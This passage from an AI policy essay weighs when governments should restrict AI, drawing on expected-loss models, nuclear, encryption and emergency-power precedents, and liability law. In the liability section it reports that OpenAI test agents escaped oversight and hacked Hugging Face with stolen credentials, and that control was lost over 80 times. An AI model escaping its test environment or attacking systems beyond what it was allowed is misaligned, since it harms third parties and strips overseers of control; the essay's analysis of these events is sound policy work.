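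Much of the argument over AI policy is about e and h, so two people can agree on p and still want opposite policies. Kapoor and Narayanan expect open-weight models to catch up within months, which makes e small for an order against one company. They also expect warnings before a catastrophe, which makes h small. People who expect AI to improve itself soon think h is large. So do people persuaded by Barnett that the window for government action is closing, because a government that has lost the means to act will face the danger unprotected. The value of p still matters, because at 1 percent restricting now would be the worse choice in every row.

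The example also shows how much information could be worth. If a reporting rule cut h from 0.5 to 0.1 by bringing evidence sooner, the cost of the best policy would fall from 7 to 5.7. The rule would therefore be worth up to 1.3, about two thirds of the cost of the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make better evidence a policy goal, and say researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI in practice.

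How much a delay reduces risk depends on what people do with the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examined a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1 percent a month. The regulator also promises to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival country can't take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the risk the cap allows, so safety research must halve that risk almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could both meet the cap and limit the delay to a year.

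Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan used the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. The exact figures are therefore not much use as forecasts, but they show that supporters of a pause need evidence about safety research as well as about danger.

### When the restriction does harm

A restriction could make a catastrophe more likely, in which case e is below zero. No probability of danger can then justify the restriction, and a higher probability makes the case for it worse. With e = −0.1 and a 10 percent probability of danger, the expected loss is 13 from restricting now and 10 from doing nothing.

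Gan describes one way that slowing AI development could increase the total danger. Some of the danger comes from each advance to a stronger model, and some comes from continuing to run existing models. A slowdown spreads the same advances over a longer time, so society is exposed to each model for longer. Unless companies use the extra time to make AI safer, the total danger rises. Winter and Bullock add that if democracies hold back, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue.

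Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about safeguards that keep control in the developers' hands. For example, a chatbot might get access to a user's search history and more freedom to decide for itself, so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. This would give AI systems some of the power that people fear they will misuse. But a pause during which companies do safety research, or an international limit that also binds rivals, would avoid some of these problems. Because e depends on the proposal, there is no single value for regulation in general.

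A restriction may also do more harm than it seems because it is hard to undo. If officials expect to lift it within a year but it lasts for decades, C might be 6 instead of 2, and the threshold at e = 0.5 would rise from 4 to 12 percent. Inaction can also be hard to undo, for example if it allows a company to release the weights of a dangerous model.

The largest cost may be benefits that would themselves save lives. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now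 raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These figures show when average life expectancy would rise, not whether a risk is acceptable. They leave out future generations, and Bostrom said in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

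The 97 percent figure also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for a delay, the best policy is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Even a model that gives great weight to the benefits of AI can therefore favor a delay, and the length of that delay depends largely on the same unknown as in Gan's model.

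### Can the worst case outweigh everything else?

Some risks have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Share prices have fat tails, unlike human height, which never reaches ten feet. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the main American share index from 1871 to 2021 was 50 percent, compared with the about 16 percent expected under a bell curve.

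The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails can dominate cost-benefit analysis. Extreme events are too rare for people to learn their true frequency, so the estimated chance of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets bigger (a "fat tail"), while the harm grows very quickly as society approaches ruin. Under his assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem" and described as a generalised precautionary principle. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other dangers it might cover, but considered climate change more pressing.

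William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it fits the real world. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that the theorem would require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. In a simplified version, α, which measures people's aversion to risk, must be at least k + 1, where k measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Using economic disasters since 1950, Nordhaus put k at around 3, so α would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is less reassuring about AI, because past wars and depressions are poor guides to what would happen if people lost control of it.

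Another of Nordhaus's points does apply to AI. Outcomes that no policy can prevent should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they are. In the worked example, L matters only when multiplied by e. Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending either. He wanted more research into how fat the tail is, and ways to make it thinner ready in case it proves alarmingly fat. This is close to preserving options.

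Extinction raises the same problem in its most extreme form. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of its cost, $600 trillion. If a restriction cost $1 trillion and prevented half the expected loss, its benefits would exceed its cost once the chance of extinction passed a third of one percent. If it prevented a tenth, the threshold would be 1.7 percent. Those thresholds are demanding but ordinary, but if officials also count everyone who might ever live, the estimated loss becomes so large that almost any chance of extinction seems to justify almost any cost.

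Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm or benefit decide what to do, and few people accept it. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and on this reasoning governments should perhaps have banned them. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should trust a calculation less when its enormous expected benefit rests on weak evidence. This reply works well for far-fetched dangers, but less well against people who think an AI catastrophe is quite likely, such as the AI Futures Project, whose worked example gives a 75 percent chance if development continues at full speed.

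A better reply to those people is that enormous stakes may lie on both sides. Winter and Bullock point out that AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Suppose a restriction has a 60 percent chance of cutting the expected loss by half and a 40 percent chance of raising it by three quarters. Its average effect is zero, so the restriction isn't worthwhile however large the potential loss is. Very high stakes therefore make it more important to know whether a restriction would help, but they can't substitute for knowing it.

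### Policies for rival pictures of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI, so they want policies that work reasonably well whichever view is right. The worked example gives a rough idea of how large a loss each mistake would cause. With e = 0.5, a government that never restricted AI loses 100 instead of 52 if the danger is real, a difference of 48. If the danger isn't real, a government that restricted AI loses 2 unnecessarily. An official who mainly wants to avoid the bigger mistake would therefore restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that if AI is a normal technology, concentrating it in a few companies would cause a loss far greater than 2. That loss would have to exceed 48 to change the result when e = 0.5, but only 8 when e = 0.1.

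They also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this concern motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill. It is a serious reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But people who never agreed to be exposed to a dangerous model can make a similar complaint, since the developer is acting on a controversial belief that the model is safe. The principle is most convincing when the people being restricted endanger nobody else.

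The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" also do well in the worked example. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection can bring evidence sooner and so reduce h. Technical staff can help a government design a restriction that works, which raises e. Defences against attack reduce L. Officials can adopt all these measures without agreeing on p, but they may still have to decide whether to allow or stop a model.

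## What happened when governments took exceptional powers over earlier technologies?

People who want strong government powers over AI often cite nuclear weapons, which far fewer countries have built than leaders once feared. Their opponents cite encryption, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s before largely giving up. Neither technology is much like AI, so their differences from AI matter as much as the results of government intervention.

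### Nuclear weapons and the uranium bottleneck

According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), governments tried to bring nuclear technology under international control almost as soon as it existed, through a United Nations proposal called the Baruch Plan. That attempt failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to build any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these other members keep their promise.

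The inspectors can do this because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent, and reaching that level takes a plant with many centrifuges. Inspectors measure the enrichment, seal the stores, install cameras and check their findings against the government's accounts. If material goes missing, they may find out before anyone has built a bomb.

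In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason the number stayed low, since the United States also protected allies that could have built their own weapons. The treaty also had clear failures: India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

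In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation among the burdens. False alarms can also do harm. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons programmes Iraq no longer had.

### Can chips play the part of uranium?

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that both are dual-use and expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, and can be counted by inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of 2022 as the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime. It proposes a treaty under which members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country that had failed to satisfy an international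 inspection agency.

Chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium for several reasons. They give off no radiation, so border guards have more trouble detecting smuggled ones. They also have no equivalent of an enrichment level, because the same chip can train a medical model or a dangerous one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, discusses a proposal to develop technical ways of telling permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them, whereas every bomb uses up its own uranium. The review notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. As Barnett points out, better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.

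The review also cites the researcher Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful. He thinks governments could make an AI agreement about as manageable to verify as past nuclear agreements, but they would have to focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Time may be the larger problem, because the nuclear regime took decades to build. Overall, chips seem to be a usable point of control for the largest training runs, as long as those runs still need huge data centres.

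### Did strict rules on nuclear power cost lives?

The history of nuclear power suggests that caution can also do harm. American regulators tightened their safety rules during the 1970s, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Critics say the rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that power companies burned more coal, which kills people through air pollution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide. If that is roughly right, building more reactors could have saved many more people.

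Japan offers more direct evidence about shutdowns. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it closed its reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

Defenders of strict rules answer that regulation was only one of the American industry's problems. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, borrowing became expensive, and companies managed construction badly. They had cancelled dozens of reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident. The estimate of lives lost also assumes that coal would have replaced each missing reactor, and it leaves out any accidents that the rules prevented. The evidence that replacing nuclear power with coal causes deaths is strong, but it is much less certain how much of the blame belongs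 to safety rules.

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths, but the worst case for nuclear power is much more limited than the one people fear from AI, because a reactor can't be copied the way an AI model can, and a reactor accident mostly harms one region. The American nuclear rules also came from an agency that Congress had created, which shows that ordinary regulation can do great harm without any emergency power.

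### Encryption

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and they could generally get one only for weak versions. A common limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student found one such key in eight days by using about 120 computers to try possible values.

The U.S. government also wanted access to encrypted conversations within the country. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the part that gave police access, and hardly anyone bought phones with the chip.

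Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were investigating the programmer Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters had published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. In another case, a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, though it later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government removed most of the export controls in 2000.

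Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Export controls meant to protect national security left Americans less secure even after the government abandoned them. In 2015, 15 years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

Encryption is probably the best precedent for people who doubt that governments can restrict software. But it is mainly a defensive tool, and officials feared that it would hide evidence from the police, not that it would carry out attacks, so it is a poor guide to a model that can hack a hospital. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recommends caution about using encryption as a guide for AI that is widely accessible and may pose great risks. The legal history may be more relevant,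 because a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, like publishing source code, although people can't read weights as they can read code.

### Instructions for making bombs

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill on bomb-making information. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the first draft would have made it a crime to put any such information on the internet, which might have covered chemistry teachers. The version Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

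Kapoor and Narayanan would like to see that change in AI policy, but it works only if prosecutors can show what the publisher knew. A company that releases a powerful model usually knows nothing about the individual criminals who will use it. The narrower law also relies on punishment after the fact, which is reasonable for a single bombing but much less so for a pandemic.

### The pause on genetic engineering

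In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, chaired by Paul Berg, asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Researchers largely complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards.

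Scientists matched the safeguards for genetic engineering experiments to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as experiments went ahead without the feared disasters. By 1982 patients could take insulin made by modified bacteria.

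Asilomar is the clearest example of a temporary halt that became routine regulation, but it had advantages that AI lacks. The researchers themselves asked for the pause, a fairly small number of laboratories could do the work, and a single agency could withhold money from those that broke the rules. Leading AI companies compete for customers and investors, and no public funder has comparable leverage over them. The scientists also largely set aside deliberate misuse, which is now one of the main worries about AI. Even so, Vermeer thinks governance like that of genetic engineering may suit AI that is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous.

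### Why American emergencies last so long

The measures described so far concerned particular technologies. Among these precedents, opponents of extraordinary intervention worry most about general emergency powers, which let a president act on almost any subject after declaring a national emergency.

Congress has tried to limit these powers before. In the 1970s its investigators discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes the two laws that followed. A 1976 law requires the president to renew each emergency every year. A 1977 law was supposed to narrow the president's emergency powers over the economy, but it has become the main legal basis for sanctions.

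Presidents had used the 1977 law in 77 emergencies by September 2025, and 46 of those were still in force. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The hostages came home in 1981, but President Trump extended the emergency for another year in November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gave the reason that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 emergencies in force in 2025, including those under other laws.

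Emergencies last because ending one is harder than renewing it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's approval. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, so the president can now block the attempt unless two thirds of each house vote to override. Both houses voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* finds that Congress has effectively ended only one emergency. Some are forgotten. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, no president appears to have formally ended or renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency.

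Governments can also use old emergency declarations for new purposes. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking in 2015, and it is still in force. The Brennan Center lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI among the orders that amended it.

Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that presidents now use emergencies to avoid Congress. Excluding sanctions, Trump issued about as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any earlier president this century issued in a whole presidency. He declared an energy emergency over a supposed power shortage while his administration was blocking wind farms. Diamond recalls that when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

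The totals make the record look slightly worse than it is. Presidents have let 31 of the 77 economic emergencies end, including those aimed at apartheid South Africa and at Nicaragua in the 1980s. Many of those still in force are sanctions against particular foreign governments or criminals, and Congress has often told presidents to impose sanctions this way, so a long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. But anyone who supports an emergency order on AI because they think it will be brief should expect it to outlast the danger unless someone other than the president must approve its renewal.

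### Surveillance after 2001 and the pandemic

President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Every president since has renewed it, and Trump's renewal in September 2026 was the 25th in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). But Bush went to Congress for his most lasting measures, as the legal scholar Michael McConnell stresses in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, so most of the new surveillance powers came from a normal vote.

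One section of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let investigators demand business records. The government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section expire in 2020. Because the section had an expiry date, Congress had to vote repeatedly on whether to renew it, but those votes did little good while most of the public didn't know how officials were using it.

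By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over the pandemic. The emergency was real, and infectious disease is one of the better reasons for quick public action because each infected person endangers others. Many governments still went further than they needed to. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *This time is different?* that many had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia banned large gatherings and then argued that its parliament could not meet, so parliament did not confirm the emergency, which the constitution required it to do.

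The US Supreme Court did impose some limits. It blocked a broad rule requiring workers to be vaccinated and a ban on evictions that the Biden administration had extended after Congress let it lapse. Congress ended the Covid-19 national emergency in April 2023, three years after it began.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done the most systematic work on this question. They scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and which powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared deaths in natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. Disasters such as earthquakes suit this comparison because governments don't cause them.

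Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, the opposite of what such powers are meant to achieve. The power to suspend rights accounted for much of the pattern. Human rights also suffered more in countries where governments could easily declare an emergency.

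This is good evidence against assuming that more power means a better response, but it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. Bjørnskov and Voigt controlled for income and type of government, which only partly solves this problem. The pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which suggests that the constitution may partly reflect how a country is governed generally.

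Their research on terrorism has a similar weakness. They found that countries under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks and that repression increased. The finding about repression is easy to believe, but the one about attacks is harder to interpret because governments tend to declare emergencies when they already expect more violence.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. Among emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. A vague power to act against "AI risks" would therefore be more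 worrying than a power to act against one specified danger.

None of these studies covers a technology. After an earthquake, a government mostly needs to organise rescue work, and censoring newspapers doesn't help, whereas an order to stop a dangerous AI model might itself remove the danger. The studies are better evidence of how governments behave once they have emergency powers than of whether such an order would work.

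### Which features went with success?

The table compares the main cases on three features that might explain why some measures worked better than others.

| Measure | Physical bottleneck | Wide agreement | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong | Yes, among most countries | 25 years at first, then made permanent | Few new nuclear powers |
| Encryption controls | None | No | None | Mostly abandoned after about a decade of dispute |
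| Pause on DNA experiments | Partial: few laboratories had the skills | Yes, among scientists | Until the conference | Routine guidelines |
| Phone-record collection | Partial: phone companies held the records | At first, but the programme was secret | Yes, and Congress had to renew it | Little proven benefit, ended after leaks |
| US national emergencies | Varies | Not required | One year, but the president can renew alone | Often last nearly a decade |

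Officials' ability to enforce a restriction seems to depend most on whether there is a physical bottleneck. Agreement matters because people who accept a rule help enforce it, as the biologists did, while programmers who rejected the encryption controls put their skills into defeating them. An end date helps mainly when someone other than the holder of the power must approve an extension. These few famous cases can suggest explanations but not establish them.

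By these standards, an international limit on very large training runs has the better precedents, if the United States and China both accept it. Chips and data centres would be a partial bottleneck for such runs. An American order against software that foreign developers can soon match looks more like the encryption controls.

Success is also hard to recognise, because a prevented disaster leaves little trace. No known epidemic has come from the experiments that worried Berg's group. The safeguards may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. The best clue is that officials relaxed the rules and the disasters still didn't come, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated. The same test would be unsafe for nuclear weapons, because it would mean loosening controls on enriched uranium.

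The harms of restriction can be just as hard to see. Nobody can name the people who would have lived if a particular reactor had replaced a coal plant, or the companies that never started because they couldn't export secure software. A list of extraordinary measures will also tend to include the scandals and leave out some of the successes, because people stop thinking of a strict measure as extraordinary once it has worked for long enough, as happened with drug approval.

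## How far do liability law and existing regulators reach?

Under existing law, courts can make an AI company pay for damage or change its practices, and some agencies license machines that run on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that the law is far from settled. Few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent does damage, or how careful its developer has to be.

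### What an injured person has to prove

Most claims over accidental harm rest on negligence. The person suing must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would be, and thereby caused their loss. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and wipes its records. American courts readily find a duty to avoid physically injuring strangers, but are more reluctant to find one when a stranger has only lost money, as the supplier has.

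Judges sometimes decide whether a company breached its duty by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss the precaution would prevent. The formula applies cost-benefit analysis to one company, so it is also hard to use when probabilities are unknown. And if no known precaution would have stopped an AI agent from causing harm, its developer was probably not negligent in how it built the agent, however dangerous the agent was.

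The supplier must also trace the damage to something the developer did wrong. But the shop's instructions helped shape the agent's behaviour, and engineers often can't explain why a model acted as it did. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that this unpredictability worries insurers because it makes foreseeability and causation hard to establish.

A claim against a developer is harder to win when a third party misused the model. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the attacker may be abroad or impossible to identify, so the hospital will seek compensation from the developer. But a deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury, unless the developer should have foreseen that kind of crime and guarded against it. AI companies publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models, which makes it easier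 to show that they should have foreseen a crime. That gives companies a reason to publish less, so a government that relies on liability may also need disclosure rules.

Florida is testing these arguments in a lawsuit it filed in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint refers to two shootings, Action News Jax reports. To prove negligence over the shootings, Florida would have to connect the gunmen's crimes to something OpenAI should have done differently.

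Under product liability law, an injured person may not have to prove that a product's maker was careless. The maker is liable if the product has a defect in manufacture or design, or lacks an adequate warning. But many American courts find a design defective only if a safer one was feasible, so the parties still argue over much of what they would if the test were reasonable care. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability rules to AI developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also treat a business as a developer if it substantially modified an AI system or deliberately misused it, and would prohibit contracts from unreasonably limiting liability.

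Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general sue over unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising safeguards that don't exist, without waiting for an injured customer. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that these powers and state injury law could both make AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

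Courts have less trouble with everyday harms. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Existing law was enough because the publisher was obvious and no criminal had intervened.

### California's case against OpenAI

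A harder test of existing law began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were still in testing, so Bonta does not have to address misuse by a third party.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The first forbids unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. The second covers public nuisances, conditions that endanger a whole community, and lets the state ask a judge to end a danger without first adding up each victim's losses.

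Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it deliberately left out safeguards while testing models it knew could hack. Bonta says the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has also admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

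OpenAI could answer that expecting a model to misbehave does not mean expecting this particular attack. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). But OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so an attempt to hack something was not a remote possibility. Any of the 80 incidents that came before the attack would also weaken a claim of surprise.

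OpenAI replied publicly that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Showing that the whole industry shares the problem would not be a complete defence to negligence. In 1932 Judge Hand found tugboat owners negligent for lacking working radios, although most of the industry had none. Bonta's claims rest on different laws, but a court may find the argument no more persuasive under them.

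Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Such an order would resemble regulation more than compensation, and the judge would need technical help to write and supervise it. Courts have also disagreed about what nuisance law covers. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid maker in 2021.

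The case may produce useful information whoever wins. Bonta began investigating after the attack and complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A court can compel fuller answers, but the lawsuit could take years, and OpenAI will have trained many more models by then.

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That might help someone like the supplier in the earlier example.

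Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a separate bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley said before the hearing that companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Ohm pointed out that existing hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for people. He asked Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. That would cover more cases than a recklessness test, but it would also make developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

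### Why California could stop Waymo so quickly

Waymo needs permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run its driverless cars, so the DMV could restrict them without suing. On 11 November 2026 it barred the cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV had already tried milder corrections. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026).

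Waymo then stopped using freeways in every American market, although the order applied only in California. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in the state twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also issued two safety recalls that month, one before the company had a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

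Waymo said the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. So the DMV acted before anyone was hurt, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary measure. Few people would call the restriction extraordinary, though, because it applied to the company making the mistakes and came from an agency that already had power over its permits.

Several features of driverless cars made this possible. Other drivers could see the mistakes, and one filmed a Waymo trying to get past the patrol officers. Everyone knew which company operated the cars. The DMV could ban them from freeways and still allow them on city streets. Regulators can also compare accidents with miles driven. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis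 crash far less than humans* (2026). If that figure holds on freeways, a long ban could cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers.

A general-purpose model lacks most of these features. No American agency licenses such models, so there is no permit to suspend. People may use the same model to write school reports and to search for software flaws. Neither use takes place in public, and criminals will try to hide harmful uses. The developer of a closed model can still change or withdraw it, as Waymo can update its cars, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

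Existing regulators can control how AI is used in their own industries. A medical regulator can reject an unsafe diagnostic tool whichever model it uses, and a bank regulator can restrict automated lending. These powers cover a large share of AI's ordinary risks, but they don't extend to AI companies' internal tests, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from.

### Treating cloud computing like a railroad

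Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, would add economic rules like those governments already apply to utilities. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali 2025) divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Politicians pay most attention to chips and to applications such as deepfakes. Ramzanali thinks they have neglected cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models and invest in AI developers, and Ramzanali says cloud companies have put businesses they invested in ahead of start-ups when allocating computing power.

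His comparison is with American railroads around 1900, which had 90 percent of the coal market while also carrying the coal that other industries needed. States, and then the federal government, stopped railroads from charging favoured customers less. Ramzanali suggests similar rules for cloud companies:

- Interoperability rules would let customers move their work between clouds more easily.
- Non-discrimination rules would stop a cloud company from favouring its own models or investments.
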